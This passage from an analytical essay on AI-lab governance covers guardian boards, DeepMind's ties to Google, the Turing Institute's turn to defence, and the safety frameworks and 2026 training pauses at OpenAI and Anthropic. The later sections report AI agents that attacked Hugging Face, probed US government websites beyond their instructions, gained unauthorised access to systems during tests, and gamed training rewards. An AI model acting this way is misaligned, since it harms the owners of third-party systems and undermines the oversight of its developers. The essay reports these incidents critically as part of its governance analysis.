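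The main support for the third premise is the case of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the brand's "social mission". These directors chose their own successors. For about twenty years they settled their disagreements with Unilever in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they thought these sales were inconsistent with the mission.

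The announcement led to boycotts and lawsuits. Several US states sold their investments in Unilever, and an activist investor got involved. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors' attempt to stop the Israeli licensee's sales led Unilever to give the licensee what it needed in 2022 to continue them permanently. Unilever got rid of its ice cream businesses in 2025.

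Ben & Jerry's is a good example, but it is one of only two cases, the other being OpenAI in 2023. Unilever is huge and its value changes for many reasons, so the directors may not be responsible for all of its losses. The twenty quiet years at Ben & Jerry's should also be taken into account. Fried and Reiter's count of guardians is also narrow because it leaves out the Danish foundations that own commercial firms, though most of them have no mission that regularly conflicts with profit.

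A bigger problem is that in both cases the mission suffered after the guardians lost. Unilever overrode the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced out most of its board. If the guardians had been stronger, the Israeli sales might have ended and Altman might not have returned. Investors would have been worse off, but the missions might not have been. Fried and Reiter can reply that guardians ought to foresee a fight they will lose, and that a kill switch reminds them to. That is a fair reply, and it would have been good advice for OpenAI's directors.

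But a kill switch also deters guardians from wise but expensive interventions. Investors will be angriest when a guardian gives up the most money, whether or not the danger is real. A high threshold for using the switch helps only if investors can tell a justified sacrifice from a foolish one, and they may not have the information they need. The threat of removal may therefore make guardians most timid in the extreme events that Anthropic created the trust to handle. Anthropic's record doesn't show whether this has happened, because the trust has never publicly fought anyone, and that might be due to prudence, luck or intimidation.

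Fried and Reiter were writing before the founders got their Class F share. They wanted investors to have the switch, since investors' money is at risk, but the share in effect gives it to the founders and employees, including the executives whom the trust's directors oversee. Investors don't seem to have minded much, as they bought about $81 billion of shares in the base offering. Fried told Fortune he suspected that OpenAI might need to renegotiate its agreement with the attorneys general if its structure put off buyers, and Anthropic's sale is some evidence against that. Perhaps investors trust the founders to restrain the trustees for them, since the founders also hold so much stock.

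The trustees still have some power in a conflict with the founders. If the directors they elected halted a release, the founders would have to ask thousands of employees to vote against a body that Anthropic created to protect humanity. The founders would almost certainly have to do this in public, and some of those employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

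## Laboratories that answer to a parent company or a public funder

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors have at least some power to put the mission ahead of the interests of those who fund it. Nobody has that role at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division or xAI. The Alan Turing Institute has trustees with a legal duty to its purpose, but about three-quarters of its income in 2024-25 came from government grants and contracts, according to *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

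### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computers but did not want Google to control the most powerful systems they might build. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine 1843, reported that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract barred Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

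On paper, this board had more power over AGI than the OpenAI Foundation has today. But the account comes from an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and the agreement would have been hard to enforce. If Google had broken it after the sale, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent company, which could have replaced DeepMind's managers first. The founders could have enforced it more easily if they had signed it personally, but it isn't clear whether they did.

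They evidently wanted something firmer, because they spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out. They also suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, since they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to The Verge Today, citing a Wall Street Journal report. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over.

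Google's refusal is understandable, because Alphabet's shareholders would have lost control of a laboratory they had paid for. The founders had also asked too late. They could have refused to sell in 2014, but by 2021 their strongest remaining threat was to resign.

According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis said on the same call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. One member was Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join. A board like this can catch mistakes and stop a foolish project, but it is unlikely to stop something that Google's leaders badly want, because most of its members work for them.

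Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, in April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, told employees that the changes would speed up progress and help Google develop AI more safely. According to Hassabis in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, the merged laboratory got a Scientific Board to oversee its research, but this too consisted of insiders, whom he and four colleagues were to choose.

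The merger probably ended any realistic chance of independence. The laboratory now builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and AI search features, and Hassabis has called the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google". If it were spun out today, Google would lose the technology in its main products, not just a research laboratory as it would have in 2021.

### The weapons pledge

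After a backlash against its Project Maven defence contract, Google promised in its 2018 AI Principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the promise in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The promise was a company policy and not part of a founding document, so Google didn't need permission from a court, a regulator or its shareholders to delete it.

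Fourteen months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned after months of trying to change the company's position from inside. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist there, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

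In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. If the staff win recognition, British law would give their union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but no say over military contracts. The staff would still be better organised the next time they objected to one.

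The pledge may still have been worth something. It lasted nearly seven years, and Google lost some of its engineers' trust by dropping it. But a company keeps a promise like this only as long as it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

### What Hassabis can decide

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nobody took the title of chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that they had long discussed Hassabis's new role and that it would free him to think about AGI and science.

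Hassabis's new position is advisory, although its title resembles that of a company chair, who normally leads the board that can dismiss the chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and he answers to Pichai. Hassabis can advise Kavukcuoglu to hold back a model or urge Pichai to turn down a military contract, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai make those decisions. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, and he can use his reputation to influence governments, as he did when he proposed an industry standards body.

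Even as chief executive, Hassabis had less power than his title suggested. He could shape the research and choose many of his senior colleagues, but Alphabet decided how independent the laboratory would be and what Google promised about weapons. In June 2025 Hassabis's boss, Pichai, gave Hassabis's deputy, Kavukcuoglu, a second job as Google's chief AI architect, so Kavukcuoglu also reported directly to Pichai (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the August announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis more or less confirmed this when he told staff that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

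Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some independence and that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Google may well be sincere, but Pichai grants that autonomy and could later withdraw it.

There was also a commercial case for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and Google's models had fallen behind its rivals' at coding. Google held the head of a late and struggling division accountable by replacing him, and did it much more smoothly than OpenAI's board did in 2023. But Hassabis was accountable for Google's performance, and nobody above him had the job of asking whether the laboratory was benefiting humanity.

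Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day. He and a colleague are starting an independent public benefit corporation, with Google as a founding investor. This gives Dean a separate legal structure, which DeepMind's founders had failed to negotiate from inside Google.

### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Sundar Pichai could lose his job as Alphabet's chief executive if the company's directors disliked how he ran its AI work. Mark Zuckerberg is much safer at Meta, because he controls most of the shareholder votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would bring him back. In practice they can argue with him or resign.

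Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which gave it a legal commitment to the public. The form is similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and a public report. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported from state records. Musk had sued OpenAI three months earlier for abandoning its own commitments to the public. No attorney general negotiated with xAI over the change, because xAI had never been a charity.

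Benefit status binds leaders so weakly that Musk probably gained little freedom by dropping it, though the public lost a yearly report. Nobody inside SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can overrule him. The best argument for founder control is that it lets a careful founder ignore investors who want to move faster. Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a dangerous project immediately and keep his job. But founders can want speed too. When Musk reorganised xAI in February 2026, he told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

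### What the Turing Institute is for

The Alan Turing Institute has a more modest purpose than the companies. The Charity Commission's *Governing document THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* gives the institute's charitable object as furthering "education for the public benefit" in the data sciences, especially by doing research, sharing knowledge and engaging the public. The object doesn't mention defence, health or any other use of AI.

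The Alan Turing Institute's trustees set its strategy and recruit its chief executive. The institute's core funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) that is also one of the charity's six members. EPSRC's £100 million grant runs until March 2029, with annual funding rising from £18 million in the first year to £22 million in the last, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

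Before any minister got involved, EPSRC had attached conditions to the institute's new grant, the most important of which was that the institute reform its governance (EPSRC, 2024). In response, the charity rewrote its constitution to make the board more independent, at least of the universities. The member universities used to appoint their own trustees, but now they suggest candidates and the board chooses. There must be at least as many independent trustees as trustees from the members, and the independent chair has the casting vote.

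### The staff revolt and the minister's letter

In 2024-25 the institute's leaders also reviewed more than 100 research projects and chose to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, who chaired the trustees of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle wanted the institute to concentrate on defence, national security and "sovereign capability", which roughly means technology that Britain controls itself. Its other work "would need to be reoriented" to support this. He also wanted executives with a relevant background, according to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. He wrote that the institute should keep the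 money it needed for its reforms, but made an implicit threat by adding that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year.

The Alan Turing Institute's chief scientist said in April, before Peter Kyle's letter, that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* connects the loss of the 78 projects to the letter, but the dates don't support that. Kyle added his demand for a focus on defence to a reorganisation that was well under way and already unpopular.

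Gurr and Jean Innes, the chief executive, told Kyle that the institute would "step up" its work on defence and national security. They called it "our duty" to help protect the country, according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI*. But they said they would continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's aims and the interests of private and philanthropic funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. Gurr also wrote that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*, which cited the BBC.

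That summer, employees complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing to deliver the charity's mission, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reported the institute's response that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint, made to UKRI, had found no concerns. By early September the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. In such a case the Commission checks whether trustees are meeting their legal duties, not whether Britain needs more defence research.

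Innes resigned on August 27, according to the annual report, and the news came out the following week. Kyle had asked for different executives, but his request may not fully explain her resignation. Many of her own staff had wanted new leadership since the previous year, for different reasons. Her departure didn't satisfy them, and employees told Times Higher Education that the institute needed a complete change of leadership (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025).

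Not everyone sympathised with the staff. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) pointed out that researchers and former employees had long criticised the institute for having little impact and for failing to prepare the government for major advances in AI. On this view, the complaints came from people upset about losing their projects. Some of them probably were, but they could still be right about how the charity spent its money, and the regulator thought their concerns deserved a closer look.

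### The minister's demand and the trustees' duty

Kyle had no authority to give the trustees orders. Like other nonprofit directors, they owe their loyalty to the charity's purpose. British company law also requires them to act in the way they think most likely to make the charity succeed, for the benefit of its members and beneficiaries. They may not redirect it simply because a minister told them to.

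The trustees could still lawfully agree with him. Defence research is research in data science, and under the charitable object the trustees may choose which problems to work on. The institute was already doing a lot of this work. The subsidiary that receives its defence and security income brought in £14.4 million in 2024-25, nearly 30% of the total. Trustees may also consider the consequences of refusing. If the institute lost its core grant, it might do no research, so keeping the grant is an acceptable reason to change direction.

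Secret work is harder to reconcile with the institute's charitable object. A charity that exists to educate the public has to share much of what it learns, but research for intelligence agencies often has to stay confidential. If nearly all of the institute's work became classified, people could reasonably question whether it still furthered education.

Private funding also limited Kyle's power over the institute. A charity's trustees must spend money given for a particular purpose on that purpose. The institute's partners include the drug company Roche and the Gates Foundation, so Kyle could not have turned all its work towards defence even if every trustee had agreed with him. This is probably why Gurr and Innes mentioned their other funders in their reply.

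The trustees' duty therefore protects the institute from a demand plainly outside its purpose, but Kyle's demand was not plainly outside it. A board that sincerely thought defence was the best use of its researchers would have made the same decision as a board afraid of losing its grant, and the minutes of their meetings might look much the same.

Kyle also has a good argument. The money belongs to taxpayers, and ministers answer to Parliament for how they spend it. The institute ran a deficit of £9.2 million in 2024-25, which it covered from its reserves. A government that funds a national institute for a decade has a duty to ask whether it is useful. Kyle was entitled to ask for different work and to stop paying if he didn't get it. It is more doubtful that he should have involved himself in choosing executives, because that is the trustees' job.

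### The Turing Institute at the end of 2026

Kyle left his post in the September 2025 reshuffle, but the government kept his policy. UKRI reviewed the institute halfway through its grant, as the terms allowed. The reviewers praised its science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also wanted outside scientists to scrutinise its work again and key stakeholders to have seats on the board. Anyone who takes such a seat will owe the charity the same loyalty as the other trustees do, even if a government department suggested them.

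George Williamson, the new chief executive, has the kind of background Kyle asked for, having run the government unit that builds gadgets for British spies. He said in October that the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", which includes protecting critical systems and spotting disinformation from foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also wants the institute to build smaller models that Britain owns, since it can't match the budgets of the frontier laboratories.

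The Alan Turing Institute's exhibitor profile for London Tech Week, a technology conference, lists its focus as defence, national security, critical infrastructure, the environment and sustainability. It omits health, which was one of three main areas in the 2024-25 annual report and which the trustees had told Kyle they would continue. Some health projects may well continue, but the institute no longer advertises them as a priority. On November 30, 2026, reviewers reported "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

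### A memo or sixteen months

The government got most of what it wanted from the Turing Institute, as Google did from DeepMind, but it had to use different methods.

| Change | Google and DeepMind | The government and the Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the head | Pichai decides | A minister can ask; the trustees decide |
| Change the stated purpose | Google edits its own policy | The members must amend the articles, and the Charity Commission must consent |
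| Redirect the research | Google's management decides | The funder sets conditions; the trustees accept or refuse |
| Reduce the money | Alphabet changes an internal budget | The funder reviews a grant that runs to 2029 |
| Answer objections | Google chooses whether to reply | Ministers answer in Parliament, and the regulator can question the trustees |

In the sixteen months between Kyle's letter and the reviewers' approval, the press quoted the letters from both sides, UKRI published its conclusions, and the Charity Commission opened its case. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records that a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 how the government would protect the institute's other research, and that a minister answered in November. Google's employees, by contrast, learned about their new boss from a message at the end of the working day.

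The slower route gave opponents many chances to object, but they won little. The trustees kept some environmental work and the government got the shift towards defence it wanted, while staff spent more than a year unsure what their institute was for. Outsiders benefited most, because they can see what the minister asked for, what the trustees conceded and what leverage he had over them. People outside Google can learn such details about the end of DeepMind's talks in 2021 only through leaks.

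A parent company's ability to act quickly can also be useful. If Google discovered that a Gemini model was dangerous, Pichai could withdraw it without waiting for a review or for a grant to expire. But he could also release one against the advice of everyone at DeepMind, and the staff would have no trustee or charity regulator to complain to.

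## Who decides to train, release or pause a model

Testers at a frontier laboratory may discover that a model still in training can break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Someone then has to decide whether to continue training it, whether to release it, and what protections to build first. Many developers publish their rules for these decisions in safety frameworks, which describe the risks they test for and what they do when they find one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks.

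The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are similar in design. Each company picks a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against these thresholds and requires stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. The companies differ more over who makes the final decision and whether anyone must stop training after a dangerous result.

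### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make a known kind of severe harm much more likely, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could cause an unprecedented kind of harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

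OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can ask for more evidence, including tests by outside experts, before it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a report on the safeguards they plan, and the panel judges whether these reduce the risk enough. The panel then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he has designated, who makes "all final decisions", including whether to release the model and how much risk to accept.

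If the panel advised against a release and Altman disagreed, his decision would stand, at least at first. The panel can't delay him by refusing to finish its review, because the framework explicitly denies it the power to "filibuster". Altman or his delegate also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, so he need not reappoint someone who keeps objecting. He or his delegate also picks the chair, who makes any final decisions within the panel.

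Only OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee can overrule Altman. The committee can review his decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse his decisions. Since the 2025 restructuring, the committee can also halt a release. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee when Altman has overruled his advisers. Employees may be a better safeguard against him doing so quietly, since any of them can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

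OpenAI wrote this procedure six months before the restructuring. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, still refers readers to the procedure for details of release decisions.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

It is harder to tell who decides at Anthropic, where releases seem to be up to the executives unless a majority of the board steps in.

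Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a modest role. According to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the trustees have been entitled to regular briefings since April 2026. They can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers do not let them hold back a model, but a critical review would give them stronger evidence than their own suspicions to present to the directors they elect.

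Whoever decides has a lot of discretion, because the tests often give no clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses warning levels to alert staff that a model may soon become dangerous. If the model reaches a critical level, staff have to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. "The appropriate governance function" must accept the safety case before a public release. The framework doesn't identify this body, but Google (2026) wrote in a separate update on AI responsibility that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. The framework's governance section is one short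 paragraph, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, fairly calls thin.

The framework has no procedure for a disagreement between the forum and Pichai, who would presumably win unless Alphabet's board stopped him.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff; outside reviewers of some Risk Reports | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers |
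| Who decides on a release | Altman or his delegate | The executives, unless the board steps in | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule them | The SSC and the board | The board | Google's management and Alphabet's board |
| Must it ever stop training? | Yes, at the Critical level, until it has set a standard for safeguards | It dropped its commitment in February 2026 | No explicit rule; it must secure the model against theft |

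Google's written policy on training is the most permissive. It requires safeguards against misuse before a release, but not before further development. This makes sense if the main danger is criminals using the finished product, but less so if a model can do damage while the company is still testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

### OpenAI's August pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted the tasks one by one as it checked them.

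A few weeks later, on the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had rated no earlier model above High. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, OpenAI published the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

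On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, which can teach it to cheat. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that product work also continued, and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

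The pause was expensive, but OpenAI could afford it. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, a small amount for a company that raised $122 billion in March.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI then stopped much of the work on Astra but allowed training and tests that met the new security requirements.

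OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical, and that the new requirements were the missing safeguards. The first point is weak, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out. The second is better, since engineers can hardly design safeguards for a model they aren't allowed to run. But the framework required a standard, and OpenAI was still working out what it should be. By August 18 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

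As with releases, the advisory panel recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive or his delegate decides. So unless the board intervenes, Altman decides whether a model has triggered the rule, how much work a "halt" covers, and how the rule changes.

### The September pause

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere online. Separately, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the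 incidents did not appear to have exposed any private information.

Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. This time it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", rather than after a set period, and that it expected to have to pause again. Training had presumably resumed by early December, when OpenAI was offering Astra version 6.2 to the public.

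OpenAI paused training again even though the harm was far smaller than in July, which suggests that it was now willing to stop over less serious incidents. But the agents had misbehaved over the summer, so OpenAI seems to have ended the two-week pause in August before it understood everything they had done.

### Who decided to pause

OpenAI's posts of August 7 and 18 list the company as author and don't name who made the decision. Under the framework, the decision was up to Altman or his delegate. Altman defended it on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

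Neither post mentions the SSC, and nothing OpenAI published suggests that the committee had to force Altman to stop. The committee may well have pressed for a pause in private, however, and its chair had testified in May that it had formally requested two earlier delays.

Outsiders probably influenced the decision without making it. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry thought the pauses resulted directly from the letter. OpenAI also brought in outside evaluators to investigate after the July attack, but they had no power to stop its work. No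 government ordered either pause, although Anthropic had taken two models offline in June because of a US export-control order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

OpenAI's executives most likely decided on the pauses, under pressure from their own staff and from two embarrassing discoveries. If so, the pauses are good evidence that the head of a laboratory can stop training and keep the job, but they reveal little about what happens when the head refuses, because Altman apparently agreed.

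One of the August changes could matter more in such a case. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The engineers on duty can therefore stop a run without waiting for Altman, though he could presumably restart it.

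### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, divided models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

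Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the earlier commitment on what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from its models. The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Outsiders now learn more about the risks but less about what Anthropic will do.

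Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that had not happened. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

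In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy didn't require it. Every company has that freedom. The old commitment was valuable because it applied even when Anthropic's leaders would have preferred to carry on.

Many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. But the promise was meant to hold when competition made pausing painful, and Anthropic withdrew it because of competition.

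The criticism returned on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped commitment as evidence. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some signers wanted AI development to go faster, so not every signer can have objected to the racing. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

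Anthropic had already answered this kind of charge in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company said that it was slowing down on its own, but that slowing the whole field requires governments and other companies. It wanted the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

Anthropic could point to examples of slowing down. In February 2026, the month it dropped the commitment, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, which it reported in July, it paused the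 riskier environments for several weeks and also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

This is a decent defence of how Anthropic behaves, but it doesn't replace the promise. Outsiders heard about the February and April decisions months later, and only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Axios reported that in mid-August Anthropic was saying its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By then Anthropic had probably already paused some of its training.

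OpenAI had a written duty to halt and Anthropic did not, yet both stopped part of their training for a few weeks. The duty may have made little difference to whether OpenAI paused, but it made OpenAI easier to hold to account, because anyone could compare what it did on August 7 with what it had promised, a comparison that was not possible for Anthropic.

### If we stop, less careful rivals lead

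Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise is available to the head of any laboratory that thinks itself careful. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. If we stop training, our rivals will carry on.
2. If we stop for long enough to make a difference, they will overtake us.
3. Our rivals are less careful than we are.
4. The danger from AI depends mostly on how careful the leading developers are.
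5. So we would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone, and we shouldn't promise to do it.

None of this is silly. But the pauses of 2026 tell against some of it.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents among its own models. It found some and then paused part of its training, as OpenAI had. Nolan thought the two companies now appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Anthropic's pause is only limited evidence that one company's restraint leads rivals to follow, because Anthropic was responding to its own incidents rather than rewarding OpenAI's restraint. Nolan also counted Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause, so OpenAI's example had not led the others to do the same.

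Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fell visibly behind after pausing. Anthropic released two new models on September 1, the day after it described its pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Investors still bought its shares in record amounts in November. OpenAI paused twice and still had one of the strongest public models by December. But these pauses lasted weeks and did not include product work. A laboratory that stopped all work for six months might well lose its lead, and the evidence from 2026 can't rule that out.

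A laboratory's claim to be more careful than its rivals is harder to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both see themselves as careful, yet within a few weeks of each other both disclosed that their models had entered systems without permission. The head of a laboratory is also a poor judge of whether it is more careful, because the answer decides whether he has to give up revenue. Since any laboratory can believe it is the careful one, this argument will keep them all racing, including the careless ones.

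The fourth premise is the weakest. A reckless company in the lead would certainly be dangerous, but the incidents in July came from models under test, and the company in third place could have caused them just as easily. A laboratory that pauses because its own models are attacking other people's computers removes that danger whatever its rivals do.

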